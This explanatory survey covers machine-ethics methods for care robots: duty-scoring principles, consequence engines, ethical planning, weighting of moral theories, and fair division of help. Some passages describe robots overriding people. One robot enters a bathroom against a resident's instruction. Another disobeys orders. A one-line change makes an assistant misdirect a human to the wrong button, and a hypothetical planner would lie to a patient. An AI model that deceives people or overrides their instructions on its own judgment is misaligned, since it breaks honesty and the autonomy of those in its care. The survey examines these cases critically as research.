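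*Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) describes how a robot chooses its actions. The robot first reduces what it knows to ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether its battery is low or the patient has refused medicine. A decision tree, which works through these facts in turn, then gives every action a score for each of seven duties. The robot uses a ten-clause principle to compare the actions in pairs, ranks them and carries out the highest-ranked one.

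In the slides for *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017), when it is time for medicine, reminding the patient scores 1 for honouring commitments and every other action scores −1, so the robot gives the reminder. If the patient refuses, the scores change to those below, where the actions are listed in order of preference. The other two duties, which concern lack of interaction and prolonged immobility, score zero throughout.

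| Action | Honour commitments | Stay ready | Minimise harm | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Seek a task | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Charge | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The robot chooses to warn the patient rather than notify the overseer because the two actions differ only in how much they violate autonomy, and warning violates it less. It chooses warning over seeking another task because a clause in the decision rule favours actions that are at least one degree better at minimising harm. If the patient ignores the warning, the robot notifies the overseer.

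That harm clause tolerates any loss of autonomy. Pontier and Hoorn's override does the opposite when a refusal is fully autonomous. The two rules disagree less than they seem to, because the Andersons' robot only tells someone about the refusal, whereas Pontier and Hoorn's program decides whether to press the patient. Still, Mr Hale might reasonably take "I'll have to tell the nurse" as a threat.

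An earlier Nao prototype based its harm scores on information from an overseer, who entered the time of each dose, the most harm that missing it could do (none, some or considerable) and the number of hours until that harm occurred. The overseer also entered the expected benefit and how long it would take to lose it. Anderson and Anderson (2015) explain in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* that the robot used these figures to change the duty scores as time passed. For example, if considerable harm counted as 2 and built up evenly over eight hours, a missed dose would reach one degree of harm after four. The same principle could therefore lead the robot to accept a postponement at nine o'clock and call the nurse that afternoon.

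Like the Andersons' earlier reminder robot, this one has no duty of fairness between people. It could count Mrs Lind's distress as a harm, but not how long she had already waited.

### Tracing a choice back to its cases

Engineers can look up which clause decided a comparison and then which cases support that clause. If the ward robot notified the nurse that someone had refused a heart drug, the deciding clause might be the one about harm, and the supporting case would be the patient who suffers without the medicine. A family that objected could then argue, for instance, that unlike the patient in that case, their father understood the risk.

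The supporting cases aren't always so similar. In the driving principle, the clause about preventing harm to people covers two cases: the car should leave a driver alone who is speeding to hospital, but take control from one who is about to hit a pedestrian. Both verdicts make sense, but an ordinary driver wouldn't learn much about either case from the other.

Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, say that GenEth can explain its choices in this way. However, Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the existing version of the robot could not explain its actions, because much of what it used was only implicit in the software. They therefore represented each action as an argument that others can defeat. For example, warning defeats notifying, and the robot's explanation includes the clause responsible.

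They also extended this to conflicting sensor readings. If the robot detects both a low battery and a full one, a further reading that the battery is faulty defeats the argument for "full". But tracing a clause to a case still doesn't explain why a warning scored 1 for minimising harm. That score comes from the decision tree, for which the project's ethicist supplied examples.

### Learning from the person who receives care

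The Andersons' robot applies the same principle to everyone, whatever their values. Catrin Misselhorn thinks this is a mistake when the robot works in someone's home. *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot* (Misselhorn, 2019) proposes a program that would learn how the person receiving care ranks their values.

The work would begin with interviews to find out which values matter to people in care. Designers would sort these values using Martha Nussbaum's capability approach, a theory of what people need to be able to do and be to live well. They would then write scenarios in which the values conflict, such as deciding how often the robot should disturb someone who hasn't moved for a while. Someone afraid of lying unnoticed after a fall might welcome the interruption, while someone who values independence would find it irritating. After programmers had turned the scenarios into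 software, each new user would choose between the options during a training phase. The robot would build a profile from the answers and keep adjusting it as the user commented on its decisions.

Misselhorn also criticises the Andersons for relying on ethical experts, who agree with one another much less than experts in other fields do. The other criticism is that autonomy, beneficence and non-maleficence are too coarse, because they leave out dignity and privacy and don't separate physical health from mental well-being. This second criticism applies better to the Andersons' earlier systems than to GenEth, which can add a feature whenever two verdicts conflict.

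GenEth does not require the verdicts to come from an ethicist, so the dispute about whose judgement to learn is partly separate from the choice of software. Mr Hale could enter his own verdicts, and the program would learn a principle from them. He would have to judge many cases, though, and he might answer differently on a day when he was short of breath.

Learning from the patient is also risky because some old people feel useless and believe they don't deserve much care. Misselhorn would address this by having ethicists discuss the values with people in focus groups. But training comes later, when the user may be alone with the robot, and a woman who thinks she is a burden could teach it to leave her on her own.

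Misselhorn intends the module for one person at home who is physically frail but mentally able, and excludes care residences. In the same paper, Misselhorn says that an owner's values shouldn't govern a self-driving car, because the car affects many other people, as does a robot on a shared ward. When the paper appeared, nobody had carried out its plan, which doesn't specify how the software would turn a profile into a choice of action.

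### Going straight to the nearest cases

A more recent robot looks up similar cases directly instead of applying a general principle. *Implementing Pro-social Rule Bending in an Elder-care Robot Environment* (Ramanayake and Nallur, 2023) simulates a robot that follows a resident around the house to watch for problems. The resident goes into the bathroom and tells it not to follow. The robot normally obeys such instructions, but it also compares its situation with the three most similar cases in a store that an experienced care practitioner had checked. It can break the rule if both those cases and its settings for well-being and autonomy support doing so. The researchers had set well-being at 9 out of 10 and autonomy at 3.

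Bathroom visits lasted ten minutes on average, with a standard deviation of five minutes. When the resident never came out, a robot that only followed rules stayed outside. One that added up utilities went in after a long delay, and the rule-bending robot went in after about 15 minutes. But when a healthy resident took 20 minutes, the rule-bending robot also went in after about 15, needlessly violating the resident's autonomy.

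Better cases alone wouldn't have prevented this, because the two situations looked the same from the corridor at 15 minutes. If the length of visits followed a bell curve, about one in six would last longer than that, so the robot would often walk in on someone who was fine. A robot that could knock and ask would need to intrude far less often, but the simulated robot could only wait, go in or recharge.

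### Where learned rules go wrong

The sensors are a problem for GenEth as well. Dennis and Fisher found that the case studies for GenEth and similar systems either used very simple ways of gathering evidence or had somebody supply the facts in a suitable form. For the Andersons' robot, "refused medication" is either true or false, and it is true both when Mr Hale says he is going out and will take the tablet later and when a confused neighbour pushes the cup away. Ethicists can add competence to decide as a feature, but the robot can't use it unless it can detect it. Dennis and Fisher also point out that the features are very different from one another, ranging from readiness, which is mostly a matter of battery charge, to "good", which could mean almost anything.

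Whole-number degrees can give the same score to harms that differ in important ways. Under the medication principle, one degree of harm is enough for the robot to notify, regardless of the effect on autonomy. If "some harm" covers both a stiff knee and a fall, the robot will report both. GenEth can add a finer degree, but only after someone enters two cases that conflict, so it won't detect this problem if nobody thinks of the stiff knee.

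A principle derived from too few cases can fail to give an answer where any person would have one. Suppose a child runs into the road and the driver swerves out of the lane. If the car took control and steered back, it would hit the child. Under the principle derived from all six driving cases, taking control is preferable because it is better for staying in the lane, but not taking control is also preferable because it prevents harm. Liao and colleagues treat such a result as a tie. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases can't cover everything an assisted-driving system might face, and expect more cases to refine the principle.

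Gaps like this can also cause actions to be sorted wrongly. Anderson and Anderson say that a principle can define a transitive preference, meaning that if action A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. The principle from the first two driving cases is not transitive. For example, three actions could score −1, 0 and 1 on both lane and autonomy and be otherwise equal. The first clause allows a loss of one degree on each duty, so the −1 action counts as at least as good as the 0 action, and the 0 action as at least as good as the 1 action. But the −1 action does not count as at least as good as the 1 action, because that is a loss of two degrees. A sorting routine that compares only neighbours could therefore leave the worst action at the top. The care robot's ten clauses have the same gap for battery readiness.

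The ethicists who supply the cases shape the result, and there may be very few of them. The Andersons describe their principles as a consensus, but for the care robot, a single project ethicist developed the duties and provided the examples for the decision tree. Newer work that uses rules written by hand has the same problem. For *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), researchers asked academic experts to review the rules for a care robot. They chose the experts by convenience sampling, meaning whoever was easy to reach, and all of them had published research on that type of rule. One reviewer suggested splitting a rule in two to give users more autonomy, but a resident or a night nurse might have raised different objections.

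## Predicting outcomes and choosing under uncertainty

Whether a robot uses a weighted sum or a learned rule, it needs figures for the effects of each action, such as how much harm a missed dose would cause. Nobody on the ward can enter these for every bell and refusal, so the robot must predict some of them itself. A consequence engine does this by simulating each possible action and evaluating the predicted outcome before the robot acts. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) describe one they built for a small wheeled robot.

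### Simulating each action

The engine runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller. It takes a list of possible actions, simulates how each would affect the robot and anyone nearby, and scores the danger to the robot and to each person. A rule then uses these scores to select an action. In the researchers' example, a robot and a person are both heading for a hole. Being safe scores 0, a low-speed collision 4 and a fall into the hole 10.

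| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | They collide |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the rule selects an action safe for the robot. Otherwise it selects the action least dangerous for the person. Here the robot goes ahead and to the right, because a bump is less dangerous for the person than a fall.

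In the experiments, the hole was a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software, and a second robot that couldn't detect the hole stood in for the person. The second robot turned away from obstacles, so the first could save it by getting in its way. The engine could simulate about 30 actions every half-second, looking ten seconds ahead for each. The first robot saved the second in every run.

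The researchers then added a second stand-in, which started at the same distance from the hole. Winfield (2014), in a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, gives the results of 33 runs. The robot saved one stand-in in 16 runs, both in 3 runs and neither in 14 runs. In those 14 runs it had time to save one, but it set off towards one stand-in, detected the danger to the other and changed course until it was too late to save either. The successes depended partly on chance, because small differences in when and where the robots started sometimes meant that the engine detected one danger first.

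Winfield and colleagues had decided not to program a rule for choosing between the two, partly because they thought this was a job for ethicists, not engineers. But the robot could have picked one at random and stuck with it, without ranking the stand-ins, and this would have saved at least one whenever there was time. On the ward, always sticking with a choice would be too rigid. If the robot is fetching Mrs Lind's cardigan when another resident falls, it should turn round. It should switch when another action would be much better and ignore small differences, so it needs a scale for measuring them.

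The numbers on that scale matter more when several people are at risk. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rewrote the engine so that they could formally verify its choices. Their version adds up the harm to all the humans, keeps the actions with the lowest total, and uses harm to robots only to choose among those. With the 2014 scores of 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall, it would accept two collisions to prevent one fall, but not three collisions. Those scores were only illustrations, but anyone who kept them would be treating a fall as two and a half times as bad as a collision.

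### Turning a distance into a value

Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, used a smoother scale. Two humanoid robots played a game with two buttons on the floor, one right and one wrong. One robot stood in for a human who didn't know which was which. The other, its assistant, knew the answer and had five options: do nothing, walk to either button, or point at either button. For each option, the assistant predicted where the stand-in would end up and calculated the value of that outcome:

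q = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(d − 0.25)))

Here d is the stand-in's final distance from the wrong button, in metres. At 0.25 metres, q is 0.50, and at 0.5 metres it is 0.92. The assistant intervenes only if its best option is worth over 0.2 more than its worst option. If its options led to these two distances, the gap would be 0.42, so it would intervene. If they led to 0.5 metres and 1 metre, the gap would be less than 0.08, and it would leave the stand-in alone.

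The steep part of this curve suits a danger with an edge, like a hole, better than a missed dose of a diuretic, where the harm builds up gradually. In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) say they chose the 10 and the 0.25 arbitrarily and that other values gave similar results. An arbitrary choice is fine in a laboratory game, but on a ward the position of the steep part would determine how much danger a resident has to be in before the robot steps in.

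The 2017 robot also ignored its orders and its own safety if the predicted value of the human's outcome was 0.75 or less, which on this curve means within about 36 centimetres of the danger. It obeyed when the stand-in ordered it into danger, but disobeyed an order when it had to block the stand-in's path to a dangerous spot.

To stop the robot switching back and forth, Vanderelst and Winfield had it change course only if the best option beat the next best by at least 0.2. This rule would have reduced the switching in the earlier experiment. In a perfect tie, however, neither rescue beats the other by 0.2, so the robot would continue what it was already doing and would still need something like a coin toss to start either one.

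Changing one line of the 2016 program made the assistant race to the right button itself or direct the stand-in to the wrong one. The mechanism that makes a robot considerate can therefore serve other purposes if someone changes its objective.

These engines used very simple models of people. The assistant assumed that the stand-in would walk in a straight line and go wherever the assistant pointed. Mr Hale is harder to predict, since another reminder might persuade him, annoy him or make him refuse tomorrow's tablet as well.

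Better prediction wouldn't be enough on its own. Robohub quotes the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper as saying that Winfield's robot can attend to one kind of moral consideration but can't necessarily choose the right action overall. If the ward robot considered only danger, it would rate a missed diuretic as worse than another reminder and keep pressing Mr Hale. To accept his refusal, it has to consider how it treats him as well as what happens to him.

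### Judging a whole plan

A robot also has to consider more than one action at a time. Ten reminders in an hour are harassment, even though one is harmless and the tenth adds little to the ninth. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) points out that consequence engines evaluate single actions or short plans, and proposes a running total of how far a robot's behaviour has strayed from what is acceptable. Ethical planning addresses the same problem by evaluating a whole sequence of actions before the robot starts.

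Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, give every action and fact a number, positive if it is morally good and negative if it is bad. They then define three principles. A plan is permissible under the duty-based principle if none of its actions has a negative number. Under the utilitarian principle, the numbers for the facts that hold at the end of the plan must add up to at least as much as those in any other state the robot could reach. Under the do-no-harm principle, the plan must not cause any bad fact that holds at the end.

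They apply these to a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless a man pulls a lever to divert it onto another track, where it will kill one. The deaths of the five count as −5 and their survival as 5, while the one person's death counts as −1 and survival as 1. Pulling the lever and refraining are both neutral, with a value of 0.

| | Refrain | Pull the lever |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the final state | −5 + 1 = −4 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
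| Duty-based principle | Permissible | Permissible |
| Utilitarian principle | Impermissible | Permissible |
| Do-no-harm principle | Permissible | Impermissible |

The duty-based and utilitarian principles conflict over refraining, and they can conflict more sharply on the ward. Suppose the robot could get Mr Hale to take his diuretic by falsely telling him that his doctor had just rung to insist on it. If lying is worth −1, taking the dose 2 and missing it −2, the utilitarian principle requires the lie and the duty-based principle forbids it.

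The duty-based verdict depends entirely on the −1 assigned to lying. If a programmer assigned 0 instead, the principle would permit lying, and planning would not reveal the mistake. The do-no-harm principle has a different weakness. It would let the robot leave Mrs Lind on the floor, because the robot didn't cause her fall.

Krarup and colleagues also tested whether people could work out a robot's principle from its explanations. They analysed answers from 245 people who had read the robot's explanation of the lever case and then predicted whether it would approve of pushing a man off a bridge to stop the trolley. Those who had read a utilitarian explanation rated the robot as more likely to approve. It made no statistically significant difference whether the explanation also described the alternative to show why the robot preferred one action to the other. The findings are encouraging for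 a nurse who wants to know what to expect from the robot, but the study tested only three simple principles and one new dilemma.

### Ranking values instead of adding them

If a planner adds up values, enough small benefits can outweigh a serious wrong. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) prevents this by ranking the values. The planner compares two plans on the most important values first and considers the next level only if both plans satisfy exactly the same ones.

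Their example is a robot that delivers blood in a hospital and finds people blocking its way. It can ask them to move and wait until they do, which delays it, or sound a loud horn, which annoys them. The horn is also dangerous near the operating theatre. The robot's highest value is never to do anything dangerous, and its second is never to annoy anyone. Its two goals are to reach its destination and to do so without delay. A setting called the morality level determines where these goals rank among the values.

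| Situation | Order of priority | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Routine delivery (level 3) | No danger, no annoyance, goals | Ask |
| Urgent delivery (level 2) | No danger, goals, no annoyance | Horn |
| Urgent delivery near the theatre (level 2) | No danger, goals, no annoyance | Ask |

At level 1, the goals would come before safety, and the robot would sound its horn next to the theatre. Grandi and colleagues therefore recommend allowing only levels 2 and 3, where saving time can never justify a danger. A ranking like this would give the ward robot a firmer override than Pontier and Hoorn's extra 2 points, which a third option could outscore.

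It also makes choices easy to explain, because a single value or set of values always decides between two plans. But each value is either satisfied or not, which makes matters of degree hard to represent. The robot records a ten-second delay and an hour-long delay in the same way. If "no annoyance" ranked above prompt help on the ward, the robot could leave Mrs Lind waiting indefinitely to avoid interrupting Mr Hale.

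Comparing two given plans takes little computing. Checking whether a better plan exists is as hard as ordinary planning, and no known method for that is fast in every case. Grandi and colleagues also assume that the robot knows exactly what each action will do.

### When moral theories disagree

A robot that doesn't know what an action will do can multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, as in the calculation for the collapsed building. Its designers may also be unsure which moral theory is right, and expected choiceworthiness handles this uncertainty in a similar way. Choiceworthiness is how strongly a theory favours an action, and credence is how confident someone is in the theory, from 0 to 1. The robot multiplies an action's choiceworthiness under each theory by the credence in that theory, adds the results and picks the action with the highest total.

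Different theories don't measure actions in the same units, and some only rank actions without scoring them. Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023), in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, turn a ranking into scores by counting the options ranked below an action and subtracting the number ranked above it. The table applies this method to Mr Hale's refusal. The utilitarian scores are invented, the duty theory gives only a ranking, and each theory has a credence of 0.5.

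| | Remind again | Message the nurse | Accept the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian score | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Duty score, from the ranking | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | 2 | **2.5** | 1.5 |
| The same, with utilitarian scores multiplied by 10 | **29** | 25 | 6 |
| After dividing each theory's scores by their standard deviation | 0.78 | **1.16** | 0.84 |

Multiplying all the utilitarian scores by 10 doesn't change what a utilitarian would recommend, but it makes the robot remind Mr Hale again instead of messaging the nurse. Takeshita and colleagues avoid this by dividing each theory's scores by their standard deviation, a measure of how spread out they are. The last row is the same with either set of utilitarian scores.

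The drawback is that every theory then influences the result in proportion to its credence, even when its scores for the options barely differ. If Mr Hale had refused a vitamin pill, the utilitarian scores might be 0.06, 0.05 and 0.01, and the last row would still be the same. The philosopher Kyle Bogosian had suggested measuring the spread over a representative set of actions, which would show that the pill hardly matters. Takeshita and colleagues used only the available options because a representative set is hard to choose.

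One study trained three language models on examples based on utilitarianism, duty ethics and virtue ethics, then combined them, giving each theory equal credence. The combination matched ordinary people's moral judgements in 82.3% of test cases, compared with 71.5% to 77.1% for the separate models. Some of that gain may be unrelated to moral uncertainty, because combining imperfect models often cancels out some of their errors. The training examples followed the theories only loosely, and the tests didn't include moral dilemmas, where the theories are most likely to conflict.

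A theory that few people believe can also dominate the total if its scores are extreme enough. With a credence of 0.01 and a score of −10,000, it lowers an action's total by 100 points. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, call such outcomes fanatical, though their main concern is that credences should depend on the situation. They imagine a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade. It can deal with only one of two rooms, one containing an unconscious patient and the other containing insulin that many diabetics will need if the blockade lasts. The robot predicts that the blockade will last and calculates that saving the insulin will save more lives. But it has little time and limited computing power, so the prediction may well be wrong.

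Szabo and Modgil would therefore give utilitarianism a lower credence when the robot evaluates the insulin room, while leaving its credence for the patient's room unchanged. This can make the robot reject an action that scores higher than the alternative on every theory. Suppose saving the insulin scores 10 on the utilitarian theory and 2 on a duty theory, while saving the patient scores 9 and 1. With equal credences, saving the patient gets an overall score of 5. If the utilitarian credence for the insulin room drops to a tenth of its value, and the two credences for that room are rescaled to add up to 1, saving the insulin gets 2.7, so the robot saves the patient.

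They defend this as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group can reverse in the combined data. A utilitarian could reply that doubt about the blockade should change the probabilities, not the credence in utilitarianism. If the insulin may not be needed, its expected value falls, and utilitarianism may then favour the patient. Adjusting the probabilities seems better if the robot can estimate how unreliable its forecast is. If it can't, lowering the credence is a crude but workable substitute.

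### Looking back from every outcome

In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025) compare plans without adding together scores from different moral theories. They use hypothetical retrospection, a procedure that the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed. Before deciding, you imagine looking back from each possible outcome and ask whether your decision was defensible, given what you knew when you made it.

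Their program lists each plan's possible outcomes and their probabilities. An outcome is indefensible under a moral theory if another plan could have led to a better outcome and had better prospects at the start. A sensible gamble that fails is therefore still defensible. The program adds up the probabilities of a plan's indefensible outcomes for each theory. This total is the plan's non-acceptability, and the program picks the plan with the lowest total. With a single utilitarian theory, the plan with the highest expected utility has a total of zero, so the method adds something only when theories disagree. Designers can also rank the theories, so that a higher one blocks objections based on a lower one.

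In the worked example, Hal is diabetic, has lost his insulin and will get more in two hours. He could take some from his neighbour Carla without her permission. If he waits, he has a 60% chance of dying in each hour, so his probability of surviving is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If he takes Carla's insulin, the probability is 0.6 that both live, 0.15 that only Hal dies, 0.15 that only Carla dies and 0.1 that both die. Each death counts as −10, so the expected utility is −1.5 − 1.5 − 2 = −5 for taking the insulin and −8.4 for waiting. A utilitarian would take the insulin, but someone who believes that stealing is always wrong would wait.

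Suppose these two theories rank equally and Hal must either take the insulin now or wait the full two hours. If he waits and dies, his decision is indefensible to a utilitarian, which gives waiting a total of 0.84. If he steals, every outcome is indefensible under the ban on stealing, for a total of 1. Waiting has the lower total, so under this method he should wait.

Kolker and colleagues' experiments used a larger version of the problem and got the opposite result. Hal's insulin delivery was 200 minutes away, and he had a 60% chance of dying in every ten minutes without insulin. To steal insulin, he had to get to Carla's house, with a 20% chance of arrest, and then search it. The program treated concern for Hal and concern for Carla as separate theories. When the two ranked equally, it chose theft, with a total of 0.109. Adding the ban on stealing raised the total to 0.237, but the program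 still chose theft. If concern for Carla ranked first, Hal had to stay at home.

The ban added 0.128, which equals the probability that Hal survives two ten-minute steps and avoids arrest (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8). So the ban apparently applies only to outcomes in which he lives long enough to steal. This is an odd way to apply an absolute rule, because it makes a plan to steal more acceptable when the thief is more likely to die before stealing.

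The program can also limit the resources a robot uses to do good. Without such a limit, the ward robot might keep stopping to talk to lonely residents and never finish the medicine round. Kolker and colleagues set a maximum expected cost, discard plans that exceed it, and choose the least objectionable of the rest, breaking ties by lowest cost.

The insulin problem had only 286 combinations of situation and time, and the program solved each version in 52 to 77 milliseconds on a 2020 laptop. But Kolker and colleagues expect the time and memory it needs to grow exponentially, and recommend it only for small problems. If each step of a plan has two possible outcomes, there are more than a million possible histories after 20 steps.

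They suggest looking only a few steps ahead or sampling some of the histories. A short lookahead could work for Mrs Lind's bell, where the next ten minutes matter most. It would miss the fluid that might build up in Mr Hale's lungs over several days, so the nurse would still have to enter how soon a missed dose becomes dangerous, as the overseer did for the Andersons' robot.

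## Dividing a robot's help fairly among several people

Even a robot that predicts outcomes well has to decide whom to help first. Claure (2024), in *Designing for Fairness in Human-Robot Interactions*, contrasts this with decisions such as approving a loan, which an algorithm makes once for each applicant. A robot repeatedly divides its help among the same people, so it can make up later for helping someone too little, but a slight bias can add up to hours of waiting.

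### Three rules for two residents

Suppose Mrs Lind has hurt her hip and needs nine visits from the robot this morning, to bring her drinks, her glasses and so on. Mr Hale needs three. All the visits take equally long, and the robot has time for eight.

| Rule | Visits to Mr Hale | Visits to Mrs Lind | Share of his needs met | Share of her needs met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal turns | 4 | 4 | 100% | 44% |
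| Equal results | 2 | 6 | 67% | 67% |
| Greatest need first | 1 | 7 | 33% | 78% |

The equal turns rule wastes a visit, because Mr Hale has nothing for the robot to do on its fourth visit to him. The equal results rule meets the same share of each person's needs. Under the last rule, the robot always goes to whoever has more unmet needs. It visits Mrs Lind six times, until she and Mr Hale have three unmet needs each, then visits each of them once. Both end up with two unmet needs, which someone could also reasonably call an equal result.

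Counting needs is also crude, because it ignores how urgent each need is. If one of Mr Hale's three visits is for a heart drug and Mrs Lind's ninth is for a magazine, he should get that visit first. Prioritizing by need therefore requires someone to write a scale of urgency.

The robot can apply any of these rules using a running total of what each person has received. *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (2025) describes several functions that turn such totals into a single fairness score. One is based on the variance, which is zero when all the totals are the same. Equal turns gives zero variance if the robot totals visits, while equal results does if it totals the share of each person's needs that has been met. The choice of what to total has to be made separately, because the formula works with either.

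Equality isn't enough either, since a robot that helps neither resident treats them equally, so the framework combines fairness with total benefit. Another of its measures, Nash welfare, accounts for both at once by favouring the division with the highest product of benefits. If each met need counts as one unit of benefit, the best division by this measure is three visits for Mr Hale and five for Mrs Lind (3 × 5 = 15), which none of the rules in the table recommends.

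### Learning who uses help best

The robot may not know in advance how much good each visit will do. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates* (Claure, Chen and colleagues, 2020) presents an algorithm for a robot that has to learn this as it works. In the paper's example, a factory robot brings parts to a fast worker and a slow one. The robot should find out who makes better use of the parts without leaving the other worker idle.

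The multi-armed bandit problem is named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler faces several machines with different average payouts, which he doesn't know. Each pull teaches him only about that machine. If he settles on the first machine that pays well, he may miss a better one, but if he keeps trying them all, he wastes money on the bad ones. In the robot's version, each person is a machine, each turn of help is a pull, and the payout, or reward, measures how well the person used that turn.

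A standard solution is the upper confidence bound algorithm. It gives each person a score and selects whoever has the highest:

score = average reward so far + 2√(ln *T* / *n*)

Here *T* is the total number of turns in the task, ln is the natural logarithm, and *n* is the number of turns the person has had. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the robot gathers more data on a person. Suppose a task has 30 turns. One worker has averaged 0.6 over eight turns and the other 0.4 over four. Their scores are 0.6 + 1.30 = 1.90 and 0.4 + 1.84 = 2.24. The robot helps the slower worker next because it has less data on him.

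Over a long task the bonus matters less and less, and the slower worker would hardly ever get another turn. Claure and colleagues prevent this with a minimum allocation rate, the smallest share of turns that every person is guaranteed. With two people and a rate of one quarter, the robot divides the task into blocks of four turns:

| Turn in each block | Who gets it |
|---|---|
| 1 | The first person |
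| 2 | Whoever has the higher score |
| 3 | The second person |
| 4 | Whoever has the higher score |

Each person therefore gets between a quarter and three quarters of the turns. This holds throughout the task, give or take one turn, so the robot can't neglect someone early on and make up for it later. A random version of the algorithm guarantees a quarter only on average. At each turn, it picks the person with the higher score half the time and otherwise picks one of the two at random. Someone who always had the lower score would have a one in ten chance of getting no help in eight turns (0.75 to the power of 8).

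Claure and colleagues prove that the algorithm learns almost as efficiently as one without a guarantee. But their proof compares it with a robot that makes ideal choices only in the unreserved turns, so it doesn't count the output lost in the reserved ones. If the two workers' true averages are 0.6 and 0.4, giving the faster one every turn would produce 2.4 per block. With the guarantee, the most the robot can produce is 2.2, about 8% less.

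The guarantee also gets smaller as the group grows, because the rate can't exceed one divided by the number of people. On a ward of 20 residents, a rate of 5% would already reserve every turn, so the robot would help the residents in rotation.

A care home would also have to change what the robot is rewarded for. If the reward were tasks completed per visit, the robot would favour residents who need only a quick reminder over those who need a lot of help. The robot could instead give the unreserved turns to whoever has the greater unmet need. In the morning described above, this would give Mr Hale two visits and Mrs Lind six. Aiming for equal results would give the same split, but only because of the numbers in the example. The home would still need an override rule for emergencies, so that the robot would help Mrs Lind after a fall even if the next turn were Mr Hale's.

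### Testing the guarantee with Tetris

To find out how people react to such a guarantee, Claure and colleagues had pairs of strangers play Tetris, a game of fitting falling blocks into rows, together online. Each game had 30 turns, and in each turn the algorithm decided who controlled the next seven blocks. The researchers set the minimum rate at 25%, 33% or 50%. At 50%, the players alternated. The researchers recruited 290 people, paid them a dollar each, and analysed the answers of 282.

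The researchers called the player with the lower score in each pair the weak player. They expected weak players to trust the system less when the guarantee was lower. They also expected teams to score worse when the guarantee was higher, because the strong player would get fewer turns.

Weak players trusted the system more at 33% than at 25%. Trust was also higher at 50% than at 25%, but that difference was not statistically significant. The evidence for an overall effect is fairly weak. The researchers report that differences this large would occur 2.5% of the time if the rate had no effect on trust, but their test statistic gives about 4.5%.

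Perceived fairness did not differ significantly between the three rates. At the 25% rate, though, weak players rated their own share as less fair (3.97 out of 7) than strong players did (4.82). Some players understood why the better player got more turns but still disliked it. One wrote that this "makes sense but was why it felt unfair".

The researchers observed no performance loss from the higher guarantees, and the median team score was highest with the 50% guarantee. Weak players scored less per turn when they had fewer turns, perhaps because they stopped trying. But with fewer than 50 teams at each rate, the researchers could easily have missed a small loss.

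The algorithm may also have had too little time to favour anyone strongly. In a 30-turn game, a steady gap of 0.2 between the players' average rewards would lead the standard algorithm to divide the turns about 18 to 12, even with no guarantee. This fits the researchers' pilot tests, in which a guarantee of 0% divided the turns much as one of 25% did. They therefore left out the 0% condition, so the study compares three sizes of guarantee and has no group without one.

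An online game is a good way to isolate the effect of an allocation rule. Every team faced the same task, both players could see how well the other was doing, and a real algorithm made the decisions. But the game can't show how people react when a robot passes their door to help somebody else. Nobody in the study needed the blocks, and missing a turn at Tetris matters far less than missing a trip to the toilet. The players also shared a goal, which made it easier to accept that the better one should play more, whereas Mr Hale and Mrs Lind aren't on a team and neither gains anything when the other gets a drink.

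An earlier experiment, *Robot Assisted Tower Construction* (Jung, DiFranzo and colleagues, 2018), did use a physical robot, which handed out 20 wooden blocks to two people building a tower together. It gave them either 10 each, or 13 to one and 7 to the other. The participants thought the robot was making its own decisions, but a researcher was controlling it. According to Claure and colleagues, the division affected how satisfied the teams were but not how well they built. That agrees with the Tetris result on performance, although in both studies the disadvantaged person lost very little.

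### When unfair help comes early

Both of those studies varied how much help people got overall. *Dynamic Fairness Perceptions in Human-Robot Interaction* (Claure, Candon and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when a robot changes how it divides its help partway through. In a laboratory, 40 people played Space Invaders, a game of shooting alien spaceships, against a robot called Shutter. Nao, the same model as the Andersons' care robot, helped both players by shooting aliens on either side of the screen.

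Each person played three two-minute rounds. In one, Nao divided its help equally throughout. In the other two, it helped only one player for either the first or the second minute. That player was always the human for half of the participants and Shutter for the rest. After each round, participants watched a video of it and rated the fairness of Nao's support from 1 to 5 at three points.

| Round | Rating at 5 seconds | Rating at 60 seconds | Rating at 119 seconds |
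|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal help in the first minute | 2.88 | 1.92 | 2.22 |
| Unequal help in the second minute | 2.82 | 3.28 | 1.82 |

The ratings dropped whenever the unequal help began. When it came early, they did not clearly recover during a full minute of equal help afterwards. But Nao never gave the neglected player extra help to compensate, so the study can't show whether that would have worked. A ward robot that has ignored Mrs Lind for an hour could try it, using its running totals to work out how much help she had missed.

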